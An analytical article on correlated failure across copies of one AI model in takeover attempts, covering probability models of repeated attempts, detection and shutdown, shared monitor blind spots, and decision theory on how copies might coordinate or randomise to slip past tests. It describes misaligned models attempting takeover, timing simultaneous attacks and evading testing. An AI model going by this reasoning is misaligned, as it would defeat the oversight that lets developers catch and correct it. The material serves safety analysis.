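# Correlated failure across copies of one AI model in takeover attempts

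## Copies of one model and what counts as an attempt

Correlated failure across copies of an AI model is the tendency of those copies to go wrong in the same way, or at the same time, because they all run on the same learned numbers. The idea comes up mainly in discussions of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people and institutions and people cannot win it back. Developers can now run thousands of copies of one model at once. If the model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals or habits its developers did not intend, those copies might give it thousands of separate chances to seize power, or something much closer to one chance, because the copies have the same blind spots and catching one may lead the developer to retrain or withdraw them all.

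### One set of weights, many instances

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's responses score well on the training tasks. After that, the developer normally leaves them unchanged. To use the model, the developer loads the weights onto chips in a data centre and feeds in some text. The chips compute how probable each possible next fragment of text is, pick one at random according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat the process. Each running session is called an instance, or copy, and has its own prompt, tools and context. The context is all the text available to it, including instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of any files it has opened.

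"Copy" is slightly misleading, because a single loaded set of weights can serve many sessions at the same time. Starting another instance takes little besides computing time. Running a model also costs far less than training it, so a company that could afford the training can usually afford a great many instances.

All instances share the same weights, so they have the same dispositions and the same gaps in knowledge from training. A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, so instances with the same dispositions can still behave quite differently when their situations differ. Suppose a model tends to tamper with the tests when it cannot solve a programming problem. Every copy has that disposition, including the copies translating menus, but only the ones stuck on programming problems will show it.

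Many instances share a prompt and tools as well as weights. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the businesses, or "operators", that build products on Claude. An operator typically writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precede the conversation, and may use it to assign a persona or limit what the model will do. In one of the document's examples, an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. Thousands of copies behind that airline's help page would have the same prompt and tools, but these would differ from those given to copies that write software on programmers' machines or fill in forms in a web browser.

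Copies can also relate to one another in different ways. One instance may direct several others as subagents. Anthropic wants the subagents to treat the director's messages as they would an operator's or a user's, and wants the director to treat the subagents' outputs as information, not as instructions. Two instances may negotiate against each other on behalf of different people.

Memory also separates copies. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a post by a member of OpenAI's alignment team writing in a personal capacity, points out that instances have separate contexts and no common memory, and that many run only long enough to finish one subtask without seeing the larger job. This hinders any joint plan, because a copy that has worked something out cannot pass it on without a channel such as a shared file, and a copy with one narrow subtask may never come across the opportunity that another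 copy has. Two copies with identical input can also take different courses because the software picks each fragment at random.

Fine-tuned versions of a model are harder to classify. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the weights, so the result is strictly a different model, though a closely related one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for misalignment. Some think fine-tuning a very general model mostly directs it toward a task and leaves any unwanted goals unchanged. Others think a model's goals depend heavily on the fine-tuning data, so versions for different uses could differ in whether they are safe.

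### What an attempt is, and how it can end

An attempt is any action, even a quiet one, that one or more instances take to gain power or escape human control. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post explaining Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that the company considered. In some, a model moves its own weights to outside computers or keeps itself running unnoticed inside the company. Others are slower and quieter, such as undermining safety research or secretly adding material to a later model's training data.

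The words "meant to" exclude plain errors. They also exclude most reward hacking, which is getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, though some cases are borderline. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023), describes a range of ways a model might corrupt the measurements that decide its score. The mildest are ordinary reward hacking, such as flattering the people doing the rating or writing code that passes the tests without working properly. In more serious cases, the model alters records to hide its errors, then interferes with a server so that nobody can reconstruct what happened. The most extreme case is a takeover, in which AI systems remove people's power to correct the score at all. An action starts to count as an attempt somewhere around the altering of records, but reasonable people will disagree about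 exactly where.

The number of copies is only a rough guide to the number of attempts. A thousand instances working on one plan make one attempt, and a single instance could make several during a long session.

An attempt can end in success, detection, or a failure that nobody notices. Success means the instances get the power or freedom they were after. Detection means people find out while they can still respond. If they find out too late to respond, the attempt has succeeded. An unnoticed failure might be a blocked action recorded in a log that no one reads.

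Unnoticed failures get the least attention of the three outcomes and may matter the most. After one, the developer has learned nothing and the same weights are still running elsewhere, so another copy can try. If nearly every failure set off an alarm, a misaligned model would get very few tries no matter how many copies it had, but if hardly any did, it could keep trying with little risk of being caught. The copies' lack of shared memory helps the developer slightly, because unless the failed copy leaves a message, the others learn nothing from the failure and may repeat its mistake. But a developer that sees no alarms can't tell from that alone whether the model never tries or its failures all go unnoticed.

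### Many tries or one try

Two opposing claims follow from these facts.

According to the many-tries claim, each copy with an opportunity gives the model another chance, and people have to stop every attempt because one success is enough. The claim rests on differences between copies. They have different tools and supervisors and make different random choices, so an approach that fails in one place might work in another. Even a very small chance of success per attempt could then add up over many attempts.

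According to the one-try claim, the thousands of copies of a model succeed or fail together. They have the same weights, so evidence about one is evidence about all of them, and a developer that catches one copy can withdraw or retrain the model. Either step affects every copy the developer controls, but not copies of openly released weights, which anyone can keep running. A misaligned model that acts through one copy therefore risks every copy the developer controls.

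Anthropic relies on reasoning close to the one-try claim. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes part of the August 2026 report as an argument in four steps: a model trying to do harm would probably try many times; many of those tries would happen where the company monitors; the company would probably detect at least one; and it would then probably be able to limit the harm. Repetition therefore helps the developer in this argument, whereas it helps the model in the many-tries claim. The company applies the argument only to some kinds of harm, mainly reversible ones that arise from use inside Anthropic. It is less confident about misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, which would appear across a wide range of inputs and so in most copies. For that case it relies more on the argument that such misalignment is unlikely to exist.

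### Where the idea came from

Concern about correlated failure predates the practice of running thousands of AI agents. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would be hard to weed out, since performing well in training is a good way to gain influence later. At first they would mostly make themselves useful, and people would fix the occasional bad failure. Eventually, society would depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them stopped behaving as intended together. A war or a serious cyberattack might trigger such a failure. Christiano also argued that if people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt them to deal with the underlying problem.

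That essay is about many kinds of system spread across an economy. In the 2023 talk, Christiano explained why correlation matters so much in such a world. He argued that one misbehaving AI is not generally a disaster, because other AI systems would oppose it or alert people, but that this protection fails if all the most capable systems have the same flaw. They all behave well while takeover is impossible, because each would lose by trying, but takeover then becomes possible for all of them at the same time. He compared this to a revolt, where each participant decides whether to join based on what it expects the others to do.

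Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, narrowed the worry to copies of a single model. In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains one model, Alex, with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do scientific research. The copies specialise through examples in their contexts and further training. They multiply quickly, and people at Magma soon can't follow their work. At some point, seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to get high reward or to pursue almost any other goal it has picked up. Cotra offered this as a simplified case, assuming that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that the training method is good enough to succeed, and that the company takes only the obvious safety measures.

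The speed of copying Alex, or of applying a software change to all the copies, supports either claim. Cotra describes both as nearly instantaneous and uses this to explain why progress would be so fast. The same speed would let Magma change or stop every copy soon after catching one. This might not help, because Cotra expects the easiest response, heavy penalties for the behaviour that Magma caught, to make Alex more patient and harder to read.

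In these accounts, correlation is a danger because all the copies may turn against people at once. With regard to the one-try claim, it is also a protection, because one copy may expose the rest. Both can be true, and much depends on whether some copy misbehaves visibly while people can still respond. Christiano gave reasons to expect either outcome. A system that understands its position would avoid limited misbehavior that people will catch and correct. But a system with a petty aim, such as controlling its own computer for thirty seconds, would have no reason to wait for a takeover, and its odd local failures would be useful evidence. He also thought that if the problem is real, researchers have a very good chance of producing fairly compelling demonstrations of it in the laboratory.

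### Three questions inside the two claims

The many-tries claim and the one-try claim each bundle together answers to three separate questions, which the following sections take in turn.

Copies of one model have identical weights and therefore the same dispositions, but they may not all be willing to attempt a takeover. Misalignment can depend on the situation, in which case only the copies that encounter a triggering situation would try anything. A million instances might then contain a handful of willing ones, or none on a given day.

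Copies that are all willing to attempt a takeover may still face different defences, so their attempts may not all succeed or fail together. But if they all think of the same plan and the same safeguard stops it, the thousandth attempt adds almost nothing to the chance that any of them succeeds. This would hold even if nobody noticed the failures.

Whether catching one copy has consequences for all of them depends mostly on the developer. Somebody has to recognise the behaviour as more than a glitch, trace it to the shared weights, and be willing to withdraw or retrain a model that may be earning a lot of money. If the developer chooses to retrain, the retraining also has to work.

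The risk varies greatly with the combination of answers. If the copies are willing, their chances are independent, and the developer dismisses each incident, the many-tries claim holds almost exactly. If the developer instead shuts everything down at the first alarm, the same copies can keep trying only until people notice an attempt, so the number of tries depends on how many failures go unnoticed. The answers can also affect one another. A model that could foresee that one detected attempt would shut down every copy might hold back in all of them, which would make it safer for the moment and harder to catch.

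Evidence on one question therefore settles little about the others. If an experiment showed that a thousand runs of a model make the same mistake on the same problem, that would be evidence about whether the copies fail together. It would not settle whether any of them would try to take power, or what the company would do after catching one that tried.

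## Theory: how shared weights change the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every copy of a misaligned model is willing to attempt a takeover. The chance that at least one succeeds then depends on how correlated their successes are and on what happens to the others when people catch one. Engineers who build backup systems for reactors and aircraft worked through much of this problem decades ago, and most of their mathematics applies here.

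### Independent attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and n at 1,000, P is 99.996%. Even 69 attempts would make a success slightly more likely than not. The 1% is illustrative, as are all the other rates of success, detection and correlation in the worked examples that follow.

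This is the simplest form of the many-tries claim, and its weak point is the multiplication, which is correct only if one copy's failure leaves the next copy's chance at 1%. If 500 copies with the same weights have tried and failed, a sensible observer would begin to suspect that the defences have no hole this model can find, and would put the next copy's chance well below 1%.

### An unknown success rate that all the copies share

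The formula can include that suspicion. Let θ be the true success rate, which is the same for every copy but which nobody knows. For any particular θ, the copies differ only in their luck, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − θ)^n. Averaging this over the possible values of θ, with more weight on the likelier ones, gives

P = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^n]

where E stands for the weighted average. For a given average success rate, this can never exceed the figure for independent attempts, and it is lower whenever θ is uncertain and there is more than one copy. As n grows, P approaches the probability that θ is above zero. Extra copies therefore can't overcome a defence that really has no hole in it.

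Getting a number out of the formula requires some assumption about how likely each θ is. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and gives each θ between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Its average is a/(a + b). Multiplying the weight by (1 − θ)^n just replaces b with b + n, so the average has an exact form:

E[(1 − θ)^n] = b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)

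Each fraction is the chance that the next copy fails, given that all the copies before it failed. The fractions rise towards 1 because each failure gives the observer more reason to expect another. The number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution. The correlation between the outcomes of any two copies is the variance of θ divided by the variance of a single outcome, which equals 1/(a + b + 1).

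If the average success rate is 1% and the correlation is 0.1, then a + b must be 9, so a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. For 1,000 copies, the factors in the product run from 8.91/9 to 1,007.91/1,008, and the product is about 0.65. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 35%, whereas success would be nearly certain if the attempts were independent.

The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts, each with the average success rate p, that would give the same chance P of at least one success. It is ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p), which here is ln 0.65/ln 0.99, or about 43. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations, all for 1,000 copies with an average success rate of 1%.

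| Correlation (illustrative) | Chance of at least one success | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.996% | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | about 690 |
| 0.01 | 91% | about 240 |
| 0.1 | 35% | about 43 |
| 0.5 | 7% | about 7 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 implies a very lopsided distribution of θ. There is a 55% chance that θ is below one in 10,000, in which case 1,000 copies will probably all fail, and a less than 3% chance that θ is above 10%, in which case at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. Learning that one copy had succeeded would raise the next copy's chance from 1% to about 11%.

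The effective number also depends on how many copies there are. With a million copies and the same correlation of 0.1, the chance of at least one success rises to 65% and the effective number to about 105. Each tenfold increase in copies cuts the chance that all of them fail by roughly a fifth. More copies still raise the chance of at least one success, but much more slowly than the independence formula predicts.

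### Common causes

Reliability engineers have a simpler way to model shared failures. Suppose a reactor has three backup pumps, any one of which can keep it cool. If each fails to start 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million demands. But the pumps may share a design, a maintenance crew or a basement that floods, and any of these could disable all three together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the beta-factor model (unrelated to the beta distribution), they attribute a fixed fraction of each pump's failures to shared causes. If that fraction is 10%, shared causes disable all three pumps once in a thousand demands, a thousand times as often as under independence, and the third pump adds almost no protection beyond the first two.

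The engineers first have to decide which components belong in the same group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats this as a key step and warns that uncertainties in such analyses can sometimes exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure. An analyst who grouped all 1,000 copies of a model because they share weights, ignoring differences in their tools and supervisors, would likewise overstate how much they fail together and so understate the danger.

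Takeover attempts also reverse the usual concern about correlated failure. A reactor operator fears that everything will fail at once, whereas people facing a misaligned model want all its copies to fail. It therefore matters a great deal whether the shared cause makes the copies fail together or succeed together. The table gives three ways in which 1,000 copies could have an average success rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1.

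| How the correlation arises (illustrative) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| A 91% chance that some shared obstacle stops every copy; otherwise each succeeds 10.9% of the time | 9% |
| A shared success rate that follows the beta distribution | 35% |
| A 0.1% chance that some shared opening lets every copy through; otherwise each succeeds 0.9% of the time, independently | 99.99% |

The last row is the beta-factor model applied to successes. Its shared cause hardly changes the chance of at least one success, because the independent 0.9% chance per attempt by itself makes a success almost certain over 1,000 attempts. In the top row, the shared obstacle limits the chance of at least one success to about 9%, however many copies there are.

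So an average success rate and a correlation aren't enough to tell whether a takeover is unlikely or nearly certain. In a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) similarly questioned whether the single correlation coefficient used in earlier work on software could capture how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure probably varies from one input to another.

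### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Two installations of one program contain the same mistakes, so a second installation gives no protection against them. Designers of critical systems therefore tried having separate teams write separate versions, hoping these would fail independently. If they did, two versions that each failed once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million.

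*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment, published in 1986, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether 27 versions of a program would fail independently. They ran the versions on a million test cases, and several versions failed on the same case far more often than independence would allow. Even so, when they combined versions in threes and took the majority answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some trios were considerably worse than some single versions.

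Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation that does not require the teams to copy from each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Define the difficulty of an input as the share of all the programs that teams might have written that would fail on it. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently. But when the input is itself a matter of chance,

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

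The variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and the two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with coins. Suppose two coins each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and a fair toss chooses the condition. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

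The effect can be much larger than that. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two randomly chosen programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0034% of the time. In the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, because nearly all the failures come from two rare inputs that most of the programs get wrong.

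Copies of an AI model instead share the same "program" and often receive different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that the choice of input and the choice of program play symmetric roles in the mathematics. The invented example therefore also gives the chance that two installations of one randomly chosen program both fail when they receive different inputs.

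| Chance that both fail (illustrative) | Inputs chosen separately | Same input |
|---|---|---|
| Programs chosen separately | 0.0034% | 0.37% |
| Same program | 0.0046% | 0.58% |

In this example, sharing an input raises the chance that the two fail together far more than sharing a program does, because the inputs range in difficulty from zero to 70%, while the programs' overall failure rates range only from 0.05% to 0.85%. Other numbers could reverse the result, but the example shows that identical weights do not by themselves make copies fail together. Copies that have the same prompt, tools and monitor belong near the bottom right of the table. Copies that work for different companies behind different defences belong further to the left, and the many-tries claim applies more strongly to them.

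Language models also differ from the example because their output is partly random, whereas an ordinary program that fails on an input usually fails on it every time. This randomness weakens the correlation in the bottom right corner and makes difficulty much easier to measure. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate the difficulty of a particular input for ordinary software, because this would require many independently written programs. But a researcher can easily run one model on one task thousands of times, as several have done for ordinary tasks.

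Littlewood and Miller then considered versions that teams deliberately write by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, so in principle two versions could fail together less often than independent ones would, although Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real project. Littlewood and Miller also proved that if a system needs only one working version, and the methods are otherwise equally good, it is best to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods.

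Copies of a model that can coordinate might spread their attempts across different approaches. Suppose that exactly one of 100 possible approaches will work. If 100 copies each picked an approach at random, at least one would succeed 63% of the time, as the independence formula predicts, but if each took a different approach, one would always succeed. Coordinated copies can therefore do better than the formula predicts. They would need a way to communicate or a rule for dividing the work that each could apply alone, and copies with no common memory may have neither.

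### When one detection stops every copy

The formulas so far leave out detection. Let each attempt succeed with probability s or be detected with probability d, and otherwise fail without anybody noticing. The copies try one after another, and the first detection leads the developer to stop them all. Call the chance that some copy eventually succeeds W. The first attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability 1 − s − d it fails unnoticed, and the next copy then faces exactly the situation that the first one did, with the same chance W. So, if there is no limit on the number of copies,

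W = s + (1 − s − d)W, which gives W = s/(s + d)

With s at 1% and d at 20%, W is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A thousand copies give almost the same W as an unlimited number would. The chance of getting through even 20 attempts without a success or a detection is below 1%, so most of the copies never make an attempt.

W depends only on the ratio between the chances of success and detection on each attempt, not on how often attempts fail unnoticed. If success and detection both became ten times rarer, the contest would last ten times as long on average, but W would still be 4.8%. If the monitoring got worse, so that detection was only as likely as success, W would rise to 50%.

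If the developer removes only the caught copy, the other 999 can still try. With one attempt each, the probability that at least one of the 1,000 copies succeeds is 99.996%, as in the first example. If each copy could keep trying until it was caught, 15 copies would be enough to make success more likely than not. The weights, defences and detection rate are the same as before, but the penalty now falls on one copy instead of all of them. The one-try claim therefore depends on the developer's response at least as much as on the shared weights.

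That response can fall short. If the developer dismisses half of all detections as glitches, the useful detection rate is 10% and W rises to about 9%. Retraining that leaves the disposition in place would have a similar effect, since the copies would soon resume their attempts.

Attempts can also happen at the same time. If 50 independent copies act before anyone can respond, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. People will almost certainly detect at least one of the 50 attempts, but too late to prevent the others. If the developer can respond after every ten attempts, the chance of at least one success falls to about 11%, and after every five, to about 7%. Acting simultaneously therefore raises the chance of success even if the copies don't help each other in any other way. The copies don't need to conspire to do this, because any event that many of them encounter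 at the same moment could trigger their attempts.

Correlation weakens the simultaneous attack as well. If the 50 copies share an unknown success rate drawn from the beta distribution used earlier, with a mean of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 39% to 16%.

### Shared blind spots in the defences

Sharing a success rate helps people by making it less likely that at least one copy succeeds, but sharing a detection rate also makes it less likely that at least one copy is caught. If all the copies face the same unknown detection rate D, the chance of detecting at least one of n attempts is 1 − E[(1 − D)^n]. This is the formula for the copies' successes with detection in place of success, so the chance is again lower than for independent attempts with the same average rate. A monitor that misses one copy may be unable to recognise that kind of attempt,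 in which case it will miss the rest too.

Correlation between copies can greatly increase the chance that one succeeds before any is detected. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the monitor catches each attempt a quarter of the time and a 20% chance that it has a blind spot and catches none. The average detection rate is still 20%. But if the blind spot exists, 1,000 independent copies can try without interruption and will almost certainly succeed, so the overall chance of success rises from 4.8% to about 23%. Nearly all of the added risk comes from the possible blind spot, and testing the monitor on more examples of the attempts it already catches would not rule that out.

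Adding more safeguards does less to cover the blind spots if the safeguards tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined the strategy of layering safeguards, known as defence in depth, for the techniques that developers use or might use to make models safe in the first place. They imagined ten techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time, with harm following only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

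Dung and Mai then judged how far seven real or proposed techniques share weaknesses. They listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail, including models that learn early in training to feign good behaviour, AI systems that collude, and tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into current training, and these three techniques shared almost all their weaknesses. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses would cost more or give less capable models. Only one of the seven, a proposal to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, avoided the risk that good behaviour learned in training will not carry over to new situations.

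Dung and Mai present these as judgments. They call their analysis exploratory, and they do not measure how often the techniques fail together. Some entries in their table are also hard to reconcile with the text. For example, they list one technique, in which people break tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but concede in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The individual entries are therefore less reliable than the general point that techniques built on the same training process may well fail for the same reason.

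Dung and Mai advise favouring safeguards with different weaknesses, even if some are less reliable. They did not cover monitoring, but their advice applies equally to it. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of attempts. Adding a second monitor that misses the same 10% doesn't help, but adding one that misses 30% of attempts, independently of the first, would cut the share that both miss to 3%.

The easiest monitor to add is another copy of a model already in use, but copies are also the most likely to share a blind spot. The way the developer combines their verdicts therefore matters a lot. Eckhardt and Lee showed that a majority vote can make matters worse on an input that more than half the versions get wrong. If each run of a monitor has a 60% chance of missing a particular kind of attempt, a majority of three runs will miss it 65% of the time, and adding more runs pushes that figure towards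 100%. If an alert from any one run were enough, three runs would miss it only 22% of the time, but there would be more false alarms. Neither rule helps if the monitor never detects that kind of attempt.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured the success rate of a real takeover attempt. Researchers can count how often a model defeats a simulated defence, but the simulated defence may be easier or harder to defeat than a real one, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Nobody has measured how the real success rate varies across the places where a model works, either. That variation determines whether 1,000 copies amount to 1,000 effective attempts, 43, or barely more than one.

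The detection rate is also unknown, because a developer cannot count the attempts it has missed. It can plant harmless imitations in its own systems and count how many the monitors flag, but the result applies only to attempts that resemble the imitations. It does not cover a shared blind spot, which is by definition something the developer did not think to imitate.

Littlewood and colleagues concluded from the work on software that engineers must measure the dependence between versions, not assume it. They added that even good averages would not show how reliable a particular system is, since individual pairs of programs can be far better or worse than the average pair. Both warnings apply to copies of a model, but measurement is harder there because takeover attempts should ideally never happen.

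One input that a developer can measure now is the time from the first alarm until the last copy stops. This takes a drill, but not a misaligned model. Multiplying that time by the rate at which copies could make attempts gives the number that could act before the shared penalty takes effect.

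## Theory: what a copy should do when its choice is every copy's choice

The arithmetic of repeated attempts assumes that every copy tries to take over. But a capable model might know that thousands of copies of it are running, and that the developer will probably withdraw them all if it catches one trying. Whether the model would try depends on how it reasons about the other copies and on what it wants.

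### The twin dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each when they could have had $3.

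Now suppose the other player is an exact copy with the same information. The two will choose alike, so neither will get $5. The only outcomes left are $3 each and $1 each, which seems to make cooperating the better choice.

*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) argued that this holds for any players who reason equally well and know it of each other, and called such players superrational. Two schoolchildren in distant counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, it must settle it the same way for everyone. Hofstadter tested this on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, they would have got $57 each. Even some of the cooperators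 weren't following Hofstadter's reasoning, since one tossed a coin and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

Copies of a model resemble each other far more than Hofstadter's friends did, and the argument holds even if they aren't identical. Let r be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating pays 3r dollars on average and defecting pays r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

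Causal decision theorists reject this use of r. They judge an act by its effects, and one twin's choice doesn't affect the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but doesn't make the twin do so. Whether the twin cooperates or defects, defecting gives the chooser a better outcome. On this view, shared weights are just a common cause of both choices. Leslie (1991) took the opposite view of exact doubles. If your double is bound to do what you do, you can ensure that it throws a stone by throwing one yourself, and Leslie held that this "quasi-causing" is as good as real causation for getting things done.

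In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the money is already in place. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can accept that it is rational to become, before the prediction, the sort of person who takes only the closed box. Training likewise gives a model its dispositions before it has to choose. A developer therefore doesn't need to know which theory is correct, but it would be useful to know which one its model follows.

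The two theories disagree less about takeover than about the twin dilemma. If the developer withdraws every copy after catching one, the attempt causes that withdrawal, so even a strict causal reasoner counts the loss. Only the superrational copy also considers that other copies in its position will make the same attempt, which can make an attempt look better. In the earlier illustration, a single attempt had a 1% chance of success, but 50 simultaneous attempts had a 39% chance of at least one success, so a copy that treats its choice as the choice of all 50 has more reason to try.

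Whether a copy gains by waiting for a better opportunity also depends on the other copies. Hofstadter describes a dilemma devised by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which each of twenty people can push a button to get $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back stops being worthwhile once each of the others has about an 11% chance of pushing. With 1,000 people, a 0.23% chance is enough. A misaligned copy that is waiting to act is in a similar position, because it gains nothing by waiting if the developer catches another copy tomorrow. Each copy has to rely more on the others to wait as the number of copies grows.

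### The absent-minded driver

Copies may also face the same kind of choice one after another, with no memory of earlier occasions. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard model of a decision-maker who forgets in this way. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

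The driver can't plan to go past the first exit and take the second, because any instruction applies equally to both. "Always exit" yields 0 and "never exit" yields 1. If the driver instead continues with probability q at each exit, the chance of getting home is q(1 − q) and the chance of reaching the motel is q², so the average payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q². Its maximum is 4/3, at q = 2/3. Randomising is therefore better than any fixed rule, which can happen only when the chooser can't tell one occasion from another on the same journey.

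A driver who follows the best plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three, so on arriving at an exit the driver should think it 60% likely to be the first. But recalculating the best q from that belief gives 1/3, not the plan's 2/3. The driver now wants to abandon the plan, which is puzzling because nothing has changed since the driver made it.

Piccione and Rubinstein considered one way to resolve the paradox. At each exit, the driver could treat the choice there as a separate decision and assume that the "twin-self" at any later exit will stick to the plan. Exiting and continuing then have the same expected payoff, 8/5, so the driver has no reason to deviate from the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that there had never been a paradox, because the considerations at the planning stage differ from those on the road.

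Piccione and Rubinstein credit a 1957 interpretation of such problems to J. R. Isbell, who treated the single chooser as an organisation of many agents with the same interests, acting at different times and unable to communicate freely. This fits AI copies quite well, since copies of a model with a common aim would be such an organisation and their shared weights would contain the plan.

### Tests that look like real opportunities

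A developer can use this forgetfulness to its advantage. Suppose, as an illustration, that t tests come before one real opportunity, that all of them look alike, and that the copies remember nothing from one occasion to the next. An attempt during a test ends everything, because the developer withdraws the model. An attempt at the real opportunity always succeeds. If a copy acts with probability p on each occasion, it has to hold back t times and then act, so the chance of success is

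p(1 − p)^t

Suppose a model acts with probability p each time, and succeeds only if it holds back in all t tests and acts at the one real opportunity. Its chance of success is p(1 − p)^t. A model that always acts fails the first test, and one that never acts never succeeds. The slope of this expression is (1 − p)^(t−1) × [1 − (t + 1)p], which is zero at p = 1/(t + 1), where the model's chance of success is highest.

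| Tests (illustrative) | Best chance of acting each time | Caught in a test | Succeeds | Never acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 61% | 3.9% | 35% |
| 99 | 1% | 63% | 0.37% | 37% |

Hofstadter had solved the same problem in another form. Twenty people who can't communicate may each send a telegram to claim a prize, but a sender wins only if no one else sends one. Superrational players would each send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives each of them a slightly under 2% chance of winning.

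Going from 9 tests to 99 cuts the chance of success to a tenth of what it was but barely raises the chance of catching the model, because a model facing more tests is less likely to act in each one. More than a third of the time, the model passes every test, behaves well at the real opportunity and keeps its disposition. It could then act at a later opportunity, which the illustration leaves out.

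*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) presents a more general model in which enough tests can catch a misaligned AI almost every time. A "principal" has an AI but can't tell whether it is aligned or misaligned. The principal runs N tests, erases the AI's memory after each, and decides from the results whether to deploy it. In each test and in deployment, the AI takes a good or a bad action. In deployment, the principal gains G from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one, while a misaligned AI gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the principal doesn't deploy the AI, both get zero.

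Suppose the principal deploys the AI only if it takes the good action in every test. A misaligned AI then does best to take the good action with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The illustration above is the limiting case in which R is enormous. With a smaller R, the AI will behave well at most R/(R + 1) of the time, because above that rate it would lose more from deployment than it gained. That ceiling is below 100%, so over enough tests a misaligned AI will almost certainly take the bad action at least once. If R is 9, for example, it passes a series of 9 tests 15% of the time, but a series of 99 only about once in 90,000. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect.

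They also describe a disciplining effect. Since a misaligned AI can't tell deployment from a test, it sometimes behaves well in deployment too. When R is greater than 1/G, the principal can do better by tolerating some failures in testing and deploying even a misaligned AI. The AI will then take the bad action only slightly more than 1/(R + 1) of the time. That rate may be acceptable for sloppy translations, but it would be far too high for takeover attempts, since with R at 9 the AI would still attempt a takeover in about 10% of deployments.

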